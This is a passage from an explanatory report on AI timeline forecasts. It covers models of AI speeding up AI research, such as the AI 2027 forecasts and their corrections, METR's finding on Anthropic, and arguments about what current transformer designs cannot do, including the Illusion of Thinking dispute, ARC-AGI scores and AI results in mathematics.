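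Estimates of r differ widely, even within one group of forecasters. In the model behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project assumed that each doubling of AI's research speed-up would take about 0.7 times as long as the last, which corresponds to an r of about 2. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the group's replacement model, in which each doubling takes 20% longer than the last in the median case, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8. Both conversions are rough because they treat research speed as proportional to efficiency. The new figure leaves out growth in compute and counts only improvements in research taste. It is also very uncertain, since successive doublings got faster in 38% of the group's simulations.

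Better measurements would need data that AI companies keep private. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside these companies among the biggest unknowns.

### How compute may limit the loop

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and experiments use compute. A simple way to include this is a Cobb-Douglas function, which Kwa notes is similar to what the AI Futures Project assumes:

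P = L^½ × E^½

In the equation P = L^0.5 × E^0.5, P is the pace of software progress, L is research labour and E is the compute for experiments, each relative to its level without AI. Because the exponents are equal, doubling labour speeds up progress as much as doubling compute. If compute doesn't change, labour must be multiplied by 1.7², or about 2.9, to make software progress 1.7 times as fast.

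The labour uplift must be larger still if the 1.7 describes overall progress, because part of overall progress comes from larger training runs, which better research does not directly speed up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the overall pace would require software progress to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If software normally accounts for half of overall progress, a 1.7-fold overall speed-up requires software progress to be 2.4 times as fast, which in turn requires a labour uplift of about 6.

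The Cobb-Douglas function may also overstate how much extra labour speeds up research, because it assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. It sets the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input replaces another, at 1. If the elasticity were 0.5, with equal weights, a 1.7-fold speed-up of software progress would need 5.7 times as much labour, and no amount of labour could more than double the pace. At 0.25, Demirer and colleagues' estimate for ordinary software development, extra labour could increase the pace by at most about 26%.

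If METR is right about Anthropic, the last case can't describe AI research there, unless experiments matter much less than the equal weights imply. Even so, it is unclear whether labour can keep replacing compute as the speed-up grows. Cunningham and colleagues treat a shortage of experimental compute as one of several possible bottlenecks, along with human labour, data, and compute for training and running models. In a note about the paper (METR 2026), two of the researchers write that the evidence is not overwhelming for any of the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out.

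Better research taste can partly compensate for limited computing power, because a researcher who chooses better experiments learns more from the same chips. Faster coding only adds to the experiments waiting to run on them. The AI Futures Project therefore expects research taste to drive any self-sustaining software explosion.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model combines the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research with the compute requirement from the Biological Anchors report. It divides AI research, for both software and hardware, into many tasks. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of them. The share of tasks AI can do and the compute for running AI and experiments determine how fast efficiency improves. Better efficiency raises effective compute, which lets AI do still more of the tasks.

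Apart from the requirement itself, the most important number in the model is the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of the tasks and AI that can do all of them. If people must do every task that AI can't, and automated tasks take no time, research goes 1.25 times as fast at 20% automation, twice as fast at 50% and ten times as fast at 90%. Most of the speed-up therefore comes near full automation, so a narrow gap leads to a sudden change, but nobody has measured the gap.

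*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports Davidson's prediction that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within a year. These figures cover the jobs AI is intelligent enough to do, whether or not employers have adopted it. Forecasters used to call such a path a "slow takeoff" because no single discovery causes it, but Davidson considers the name misleading because a continuous change can still take only a few years.

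With corrected growth rates, Davidson's model dates AGI to around 2030. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034 with its median settings, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Both models base the amount of compute AGI requires on estimates about the brain, so their similar dates are not evidence that this requirement is right.

### The two methods behind *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project used test results instead of the brain comparison. For *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, the group forecast a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do any coding task as well as a company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply.

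One method extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon, starting at 15 minutes with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Eli Lifland required a horizon of ten years for a superhuman coder, and his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic required six weeks. Both gave about 40% probability to exponential growth and about the same to faster growth, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the last. They added time for the AI to become cheap, then shortened the total to account for AI speeding up research.

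They preferred the other method, which began with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. They estimated when models would reach the top score, then how long developers would need to close each gap between reaching that score and doing real work at an AI company.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the program and objected most strongly to the faster-than-exponential curve. With the published settings, it is:

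H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

H is the time horizon and t is the number of months since the start. The horizon reaches about 38 hours after two years and almost 10,000 hours, or five working years, after three. At 45 months the bracket is zero and the horizon is infinite. The 45 months comes from dividing the first doubling time, 4.5 months, by the 10% reduction, so it doesn't depend on how capable AI was at the start.

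The model's dates therefore depend remarkably little on the starting value. Before accounting for faster research, a horizon that starts at 15 minutes reaches ten working years after 37 months, and one that starts at 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times lower, takes only eight months longer. A Reddit user who ran the full simulation with the 15-nanosecond start found that the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

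The forecasters had also treated the 10% reduction as certain, even though the result depends heavily on it. One of their arguments for the curve was that each doubling should be easier than the last, because a two-month task needs few skills that a one-month task doesn't. titotal doubted this, since models learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of long projects than of short ones. titotal also objected that the model, when run backwards from 2025, matched neither the measured time horizons nor plausible estimates of how much AI had already sped up research.

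The forecasters paid a $500 bounty for the mistakes they agreed the critique had found, but rejected most of its other criticisms. They blamed the poor fit largely on a programming error in how AI's effect on research grew over time. Fixing that error alone delayed the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder by about nine months. Fixing all the errors found by this critic and another, along with a few smaller problems, moved the median arrival date under Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. After the fix, the exponential curve fitted past horizons worse and the faster-than-exponential curve fitted them much better, though Lifland called this improvement partly luck.

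They defended the shape of the curve by arguing that an AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If a finite amount of effective compute is enough to build such an AI, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They also argued that people have to base decisions on some view of the future, and that judgement informed by an imperfect model is better than judgement alone.

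The logical argument shows that the curve should bend upwards eventually, but not that the bend had begun in 2025 or that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The critique was right on those points, and the precise dates depended more on the forecasters' judgement than on METR's data. The AI Futures Project has since conceded something similar in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which calls its time-horizon method "serviceable" but lists two "huge weaknesses": nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, and disagreement about the curve leads to vastly different predictions.

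### The December 2025 model

The replacement model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, and the stage ends when AI becomes an automated coder. In the second, AI's research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's, at which point the AI is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers. The possible outcomes of this stage range from a few months of very rapid progress to self-improvement that gradually stalls until more compute arrives.

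With Lifland's median settings, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, nearly five years later than the old model did with the faster-than-exponential curve. The forecasters attribute the delay to:

- about two years from a smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone, partly because the old model had ignored ideas becoming harder to find;
- about a year from slower projected growth in compute and staff;
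- about a year from treating experimental compute as a separate input;
- about a year from changes to other settings, of which 0.6 years came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than expected.

Most of the revision therefore came from correcting the model rather than from new facts about AI. Many readers will have thought the opposite. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wrote on social media that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario", and The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quoted this as the explanation.

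The forecasters then adjusted the results using their own judgement. Kokotajlo moved every date back a year, to 2030 for the automated coder and 2031 for the SAR. Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of data. He gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2085.

### What moved the forecasts in 2026

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. This time, new measurements caused the change. METR had revised its tasks, and its results for new models continued the faster trend seen since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. If the milestone were ten doublings away, shortening the doubling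 time from 5.5 months to 4 would bring it forward by 15 months.

Kokotajlo also lowered his required 80% horizon from three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. This change is harder to defend than the other, because no measurement connects a strong model to a lower requirement.

The August update added a method that extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and so avoids choosing a required horizon. The forecasters assume that uplift minus 1, the extra work that AI adds, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the present uplift is 2, that the extra work doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the extra work has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder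 would arrive around May 2028.

The estimate is weak because nobody knows the present uplift. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the lower figure from METR's unreliable second trial, as something like a lower bound. Starting from there, the extra work has to double 8.9 times, which moves the date to spring 2030. Much of the evidence for the doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic staff. If they exaggerate by a constant amount, the estimated doubling time wouldn't change much, but if their exaggeration is growing, the estimate is too short.

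A third method extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With Kokotajlo's settings, all three methods gave almost the same date. He found this somewhat encouraging, though he had chosen the settings himself. Overall, the August forecasts were only slightly earlier than before.

| Forecast | Milestone and date | What drove the change |
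|---|---|---|
| April 2025, time-horizon method | Superhuman coder: August 2027 (Lifland's settings) | – |
| Corrected version | Superhuman coder: November 2029 (Lifland's settings) | Errors that critics found |
| December 2025 | Automated coder: 2030 (Kokotajlo), mid-2032 (Lifland) | A smaller modelled effect of AI on research |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) | Faster growth in time horizons |
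| August 2026 | SAR: even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) | Estimates of coding uplift and revenue; little overall change |
| November 2026 | SAR: probably in 2027 (all the forecasters) | METR's report on Anthropic |

Neither the group nor other close observers had expected a speed-up as large as METR reported. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In August, the AI Futures Project had judged that AI was developing at 70% to 90% of the speed in the *AI 2027* scenario. By November, it thought AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario.

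### The November forecasts

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn METR's finding into dates for a SAR:

| Method | SAR date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growing research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
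| Anthropic's figures for the share of work that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

They also used a simple model by Davidson. If software improvements alone can sustain the loop of AI speeding up AI research, the model gives superintelligence in about a year, and therefore a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027.

February 2027 is the least convincing of these dates. Under the model, a speed-up of this size had a chance of under 4%, so keeping only the simulations that match it discards nearly all of them and leaves those with extreme settings. If the model had the wrong structure, those settings may have matched the speed-up for the wrong reason, and the later dates from those simulations would be wrong too. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but could not reach a strong conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May,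 the SAR date moved later.

The straight-line method is more informative because it assumes only that AI keeps improving at its recent pace, not that the loop strengthens, and it still gives a SAR in 2027. But it depends on how close AI's research taste already is to a top researcher's. The August update cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research tasks with checkable answers. AI showed much poorer judgement on the open-ended work that Kirgis and colleagues and METR gave it. If checkable tasks overstate AI's taste, the straight line starts too high.

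Most of the methods rely on Anthropic's data, METR's report or both, so their agreement on 2027 is only weak evidence for that date. Zvi would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. He thinks many forecasters were responding to evidence they should have accepted months earlier.

Cotra, who did not take part in METR's assessment or see the unredacted report, reached a similar view by working backwards from the speed-up. She assumed that software progress had become two to three times as fast, a range that allows for uncertainty about AI's contribution. In a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, the labour uplift is the square of the speed-up, so it must be four to nine times.

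She then raises this to perhaps ten because faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner. Suppose research input normally doubles every year, which is just enough to keep software progress steady. Keeping progress at twice that rate would require input to quadruple every year. If hiring and compute grow no faster than before, AI has to supply the difference, so its uplift must keep growing to hold the new pace.

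Cotra stresses that a tenfold uplift is much more than giving each researcher a team of ten. It is as if each researcher had ten days to work for every day that passes outside the company. She notes that the figure is consistent with the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic staff reported, but METR itself gave those reports little weight.

Squaring also magnifies any error in the original estimate. If software accounts for half of progress and AI has sped up Anthropic's overall progress by a factor of 1.2, near the low end of METR's range, the labour uplift is about 2. With a factor of 2.4, it is about 14. The evidence is therefore compatible with AI having made researchers moderately more productive or having transformed their work.

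Cotra claims that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. At a constant twofold pace, the next 12 months would bring two years of progress at the old rate. If the pace doubled every six months from there, they would bring about 4.3 years. To judge whether either amount is enough, a forecaster also needs an estimate of how far away superintelligence is, which METR's report did not measure.

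### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask a narrower question than when a SAR will arrive. They define acceleration as self-sustaining if progress would keep getting faster without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. In their basic model, this requires:

a + b × c > 1

Making software 1% more efficient changes the rate of new discoveries by a total of a + bc percent. Here a is the percentage change if AI's abilities stay the same, b is the percentage gain in AI's abilities from the added efficiency, and c is the percentage gain in the discovery rate from AI that is 1% more capable. With invented values of a = 0.4, b = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the total is 0.8, which is below 1, so growth would slow without more inputs. If c rose to 1.3, the total would be 1.05, and growth would speed up without more inputs.

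Studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and of software and AI algorithms, suggest that a is below 1 by itself. Any self-sustaining acceleration would therefore have to come from AI's contribution, and c is the hardest part of that to measure.

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI's abilities by the Epoch Capabilities Index and calculate that each extra point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate from the uplift engineers report that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" but seem to be strengthening. In the METR note, two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

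Naam is more doubtful in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he still expects AI to improve very quickly and admits he could be wrong. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply a much smaller gap, since their 9% would have to rise by only about two-thirds.

METR's assessment came out after both estimates and need not contradict them, because progress can double in pace without the loop being self-sustaining. Anthropic's compute was still growing during the year that METR studied, and whether the loop is self-sustaining depends on what would happen if that growth stopped.

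Anthropic's index rose by about 29 points over the year. If labour uplift grew from nothing to Cotra's tenfold in that time, each point raised it by about 8%, which is close to the earlier estimate and well below the 15% threshold. If nearly all the growth came in the last six months, when the index rose by about 14 or 15 points, each point raised it by about 17%, just above the threshold. This rough check assumes that points on the two indexes are equal in size, and it relies on Cotra's very uncertain figure. METR's report therefore weakens the September finding but doesn't overturn it. Forecasters would need to know when the uplift grew as well as how large it is.

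AI may also be taking the easiest gains first. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps with an apple harvest but can reach only the low fruit. If this describes current agents, some of the speed-up comes from finding improvements earlier than people would have, and it will fade unless agents become able to find harder ones.

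Cunningham and colleagues point out that even a self-sustaining loop could make AI much better at improving AI systems without making it equally good at other valuable work, which may depend less on efficient algorithms. Research could then accelerate sharply while AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, remained years away. A SAR could arrive in 2027 even if the loop never became self-sustaining, because compute is still growing and the straight-line extrapolation of research taste does not depend on further acceleration.

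## Arguments about what current designs cannot do

Extrapolations of compute, test scores and research speed all assume that current designs can reach the milestone if they keep improving. Some researchers deny this, arguing that current systems lack a faculty that general intelligence needs and that more scale will not supply it, so AGI has to wait for a new idea. If they are right, all three measures could rise for years without current designs reaching the milestone.

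Each step of the argument can fail separately. Models may already have the missing ability even though the usual tests don't reveal it. The milestone may not require it, since a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), for example, could do its job without physical skills. Scaling up current designs may produce it. Even if a new idea is necessary, someone may find it soon. The arrival date depends heavily on that last possibility, which the argument does not cover.

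A forecaster can turn the argument into a probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance that the faculty is missing, a 70% chance that the milestone needs it if it is missing, and a 60% chance that scale fails to supply it if both are true. The chance that the milestone has to wait for a new idea is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34%. If the chance of arrival by 2030 is 50% without the wait and 10% with it, the overall chance is about 37%. An argument can therefore move a forecast only moderately, here from 50% to 37%, even when each step seems more likely than not.

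### What the critics say is missing

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models lack a world model, which would let them predict the results of their actions and plan accordingly. Models that produce text one token at a time also lack any grounding in the senses, according to Sarma and colleagues' summary of his position. He proposes an alternative called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which learns by observing the world and predicts an abstract description of what comes next instead of every detail. In September 2026 he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*.

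In 2022 LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. GPT-4 got this right the following year. A correct answer in words doesn't show that a model could guide a robot's hand, so GPT-4's success doesn't refute his broader claim about physical understanding. Despite his doubts about current designs, in October 2024 LeCun still expected human-level AI to take only "several years if not a decade", with some chance of a much longer wait.

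Gary Marcus, who criticised the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, doubts that neural networks trained on examples will become dependable in unfamiliar situations. He has long wanted to combine them with programs that follow explicit rules, an approach known as neurosymbolic AI. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* reports that in September 2026 he disputed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Some evidence from real work supports his concern, such as the nearly flat 80% time horizon on OpenAI's internal research tasks.

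François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. By this definition, the relevant evidence is how well a model handles a new kind of problem after seeing only a few examples. A model that does well after practising on millions of similar problems has shown skill but not necessarily intelligence.

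Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue that current models lack the ability to keep learning as they are used. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. The model can use the text in its context window, which is the text it can take in at once, but it loses what it learned there when the session ends. An employee, by contrast, becomes more useful over months by noticing mistakes and picking up how a workplace operates. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy lists this among several missing abilities that he says will take about ten years to develop.

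Patel's essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) compares present methods to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, then writing better instructions for the next student. He still gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work. That date is earlier than the median AGI date in many expert surveys, so a forecaster can agree that something important is missing without predicting a late date.

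Developers also have partial substitutes for this kind of learning. They can retrain a model on records of its work, let it save notes to files, or enlarge the context window, which for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview holds about a million tokens. An AI company could use all three to automate its own research. It is uncertain whether they are good enough, because notes for a later session may leave out the unwritten knowledge that makes an experienced colleague valuable.

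### What a transformer can compute

These claims are about trained models, but mathematicians have also proved limits on the transformer itself, however it is trained. A transformer has a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position in the text takes a weighted average of information from other positions, a step called attention, and then processes the result. All the positions do this at the same time, so the model goes through the same number of consecutive stages to produce one token whether its input has a hundred tokens or a million.

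*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) compares such models with circuits built from simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve when the number of layers stays fixed, however long the input, and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.

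The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a small circuit. Averaging many numbers is the difficult part, but majority gates can do it in a fixed number of layers. Each transformer layer then becomes a fixed number of gate layers, and so does the whole transformer. A transformer that answers immediately can therefore solve only problems in TC⁰, whatever its parameters. This assumes realistic precision, meaning that the number of digits it stores for each number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

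Keeping track of shuffled objects is probably outside TC⁰. Suppose somebody shuffles five cups a thousand times and asks where each one ended up. A solver could combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for a thousand shuffles and 20 for a million, and nobody knows a method that needs only a fixed number of rounds. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives other examples, such as deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. The claim that these problems are outside TC⁰ depends on unproven conjectures. Mathematicians have not even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a power of the input's length.

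Written reasoning steps, or chain of thought, remove the limit on consecutive stages. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass through its layers. In the cup problem, it can write down the arrangement after every shuffle, so that each step requires it to apply only one more. The gain depends on how many steps it writes:

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can compute |
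|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Anything that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the cup problem; nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Up to a power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

Merrill and Sabharwal prove the polynomial result by showing how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. Each token the transformer writes records the machine's state, the symbol the machine just wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer finds the symbol at the machine's current position by adding up the past moves to get the position, then looking up what the machine wrote the last time it was there.

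Attention computes averages rather than sums, which makes the lookup harder. After i steps the transformer has the position divided by i, so the same position gives different numbers at different times. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a function they call the layer-norm hash:

φ(x, y) = (x, y, −x, −y), rescaled to length 1

If the machine is at position 2 after 4 steps, the inputs are 2/4 and 1/4. If it is there again after 10 steps, they are 2/10 and 1/10. Both pairs give (0.63, 0.32, −0.63, −0.32), because the rescaling removes the divisor. The dot product of two such vectors equals 1 only when the positions match, so attention can pick out the right step.

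The construction uses idealised attention and a slightly modified design, but experiments support the same conclusion. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that writing out steps greatly improved small transformers' accuracy on tasks such as combining permutations, which is the cup problem in mathematical form.

The result undermines one common argument for late dates, that transformers cannot reason deeply because they do a fixed amount of computation per token. Frontier models write out long reasoning before they answer, so that limit does not apply to their final answers. Even without written reasoning, the limit only prevents a transformer from handling arbitrarily long inputs. If each round of combining shuffles in pairs took two layers, a 100-layer transformer could follow 2⁵⁰ shuffles, about a quadrillion,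 without writing anything down.

But the theorem gives no reason to expect AGI soon either. It shows that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. The number of steps required may also be impractical. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for the route problem needs a number of steps proportional to the square of the description's length, on the order of 100 million for 10,000 tokens. The open questions are therefore what models learn, how reliably they carry out long reasoning, and how much computation that reasoning takes.

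### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) used four puzzles that could be made gradually harder to test how well models carry out long reasoning. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

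The main tests compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. Each model had 25 attempts at each level of difficulty and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a simulator checked every move. The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, the reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones, and both solved almost none of the hardest.

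As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models' accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Even when the prompt included the solution algorithm, they failed at about the same difficulty.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. At about 10 tokens per move, a full list of moves for the 13-disk Tower of Hanoi would take some 82,000 tokens, more than the limit. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, but the Apple team counted failure on those puzzles against the models. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials for a firm conclusion.

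The objection about River Crossing was correct, and in a revised version Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs, along with Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The objection about length explains much less of the models' failure. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before nine disks, well short of the token limit, and suggests that they cut their answers short. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first illegal move typically came after about 40, and cutting a list short would not cause an error that early.

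*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On solvable versions of River Crossing, the model reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four, but it struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. In the Tower of Hanoi, the model had to give only a few moves at a time, which kept each answer short, but it still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies working together through dialogue did worse, often moving back and forth without progress.

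Compounding errors explain part of the pattern. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time completes 255 moves without an error only 8% of the time, so it may fail a long puzzle even when it uses a correct method. But a small error rate can't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

Software around the model can remove much of this error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The software splits the task into single moves, discards suspicious answers, and asks for further answers to each move until one leads every other by k votes. For illustration, suppose that each answer is right 99% of the time and the wrong answers always agree with one another. If errors are independent, the wrong move wins the vote with probability:

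1 / (1 + 99ᵏ)

A lead of three votes would leave about one expected error in the whole task, and a lead of four would leave about 0.01. The method requires a task that people know how to divide into small steps, and they don't know how to do this for most research.

Newer models have not ended the dispute. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extended the tests to nine types of puzzle and to models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and still describes a sharp collapse. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to study the model's own reasoning. That suits their question, but a company automating its research would let its agents write and run programs, so the performance of the whole system matters more for estimating dates than that of the model alone.

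### ARC-AGI from 2019 to 2026

Chollet's tests provide a better record of predictions because he designed them around a stated weakness. Each ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 keeps this format but uses rules that interact or depend on context. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive environments without instructions, so the solver has to discover the goal as well as the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports that people can solve all of these environments.

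| Test and launch | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2, March 2025 | Below 5% | 77% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 30% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026); 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The history of ARC-AGI-1 supports Chollet's argument that more pretraining would not be enough, but it counts against using that argument to predict a long delay. Years of larger pretraining runs hardly raised scores, and GPT-4o scored only about 5% in 2024. The additional idea was to train models with reinforcement learning to reason at length, and it arrived within months of GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3, trained this way, scored 76% that December, or 88% with far more inference compute. Models then made large gains on ARC-AGI-2 within a year and on ARC-AGI-3 within six months.

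In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra from the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models, so it is the one to use in a trend. The higher score is closer to what a company could achieve with a system it built for itself. The 37-point gap also suggests that some of what looked like an inability to learn was difficulty keeping track of earlier observations, which ordinary software can help with.

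OpenAI described the test as saturated, but the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. This is consistent with Chollet's view since 2024 that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, a high score on any one version of the test is never enough. Critics could keep moving to new tests indefinitely, but each new test has to be easy for people, and the time models take to catch up can be measured and has so far become much shorter.

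### Open problems in mathematics

Another version of the argument is that models can recombine what they have read but cannot discover anything new. Mathematics is one test of this claim. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median AI researcher surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve a famous open problem around 2054, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

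Mathematicians have not yet validated the Navier–Stokes solution, and Todd notes that this could take several years. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A proof that passes is very reliable, provided the theorem written in Lean is the one the mathematicians meant. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. For a forecaster, the Navier–Stokes result is therefore a serious claim, while the Lean-checked proofs are much stronger evidence that AI can produce new mathematics.

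Even without the Navier–Stokes result, the critics' record here is poor. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, was one of the few people to predict this kind of progress. Todd points out that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

Marcus's reply to successes of this kind, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), is that models have improved partly because developers connected them to programs that follow explicit rules, as he had long recommended. A language model working with a proof checker fits that description well. But if such combinations count as the missing idea, developers already have it, and the argument that an idea is missing no longer supports a late date for advanced AI.

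A stronger reply is that mathematics suits current methods unusually well, because a computer can check many of the answers. In the trials by Kirgis and colleagues, agents judged research ideas poorly, and nobody had a program that could score those ideas. The mathematical results show that current designs can make discoveries, but they are weaker evidence that these designs can choose a research direction well when the only test of the choice is how the work turns out months later.

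### Whether scaling continues and whether it suffices

Sarma and colleagues, writing in April 2026, separate two questions that these disputes often combine: whether more compute and data will keep improving models as they have so far, and whether those improvements will ever add up to general intelligence. Someone can expect every scaling law to hold and still answer no to the second question. In a 2025 survey, 76% of researchers doubted that scaling would produce AGI, and many of them may have held this view.

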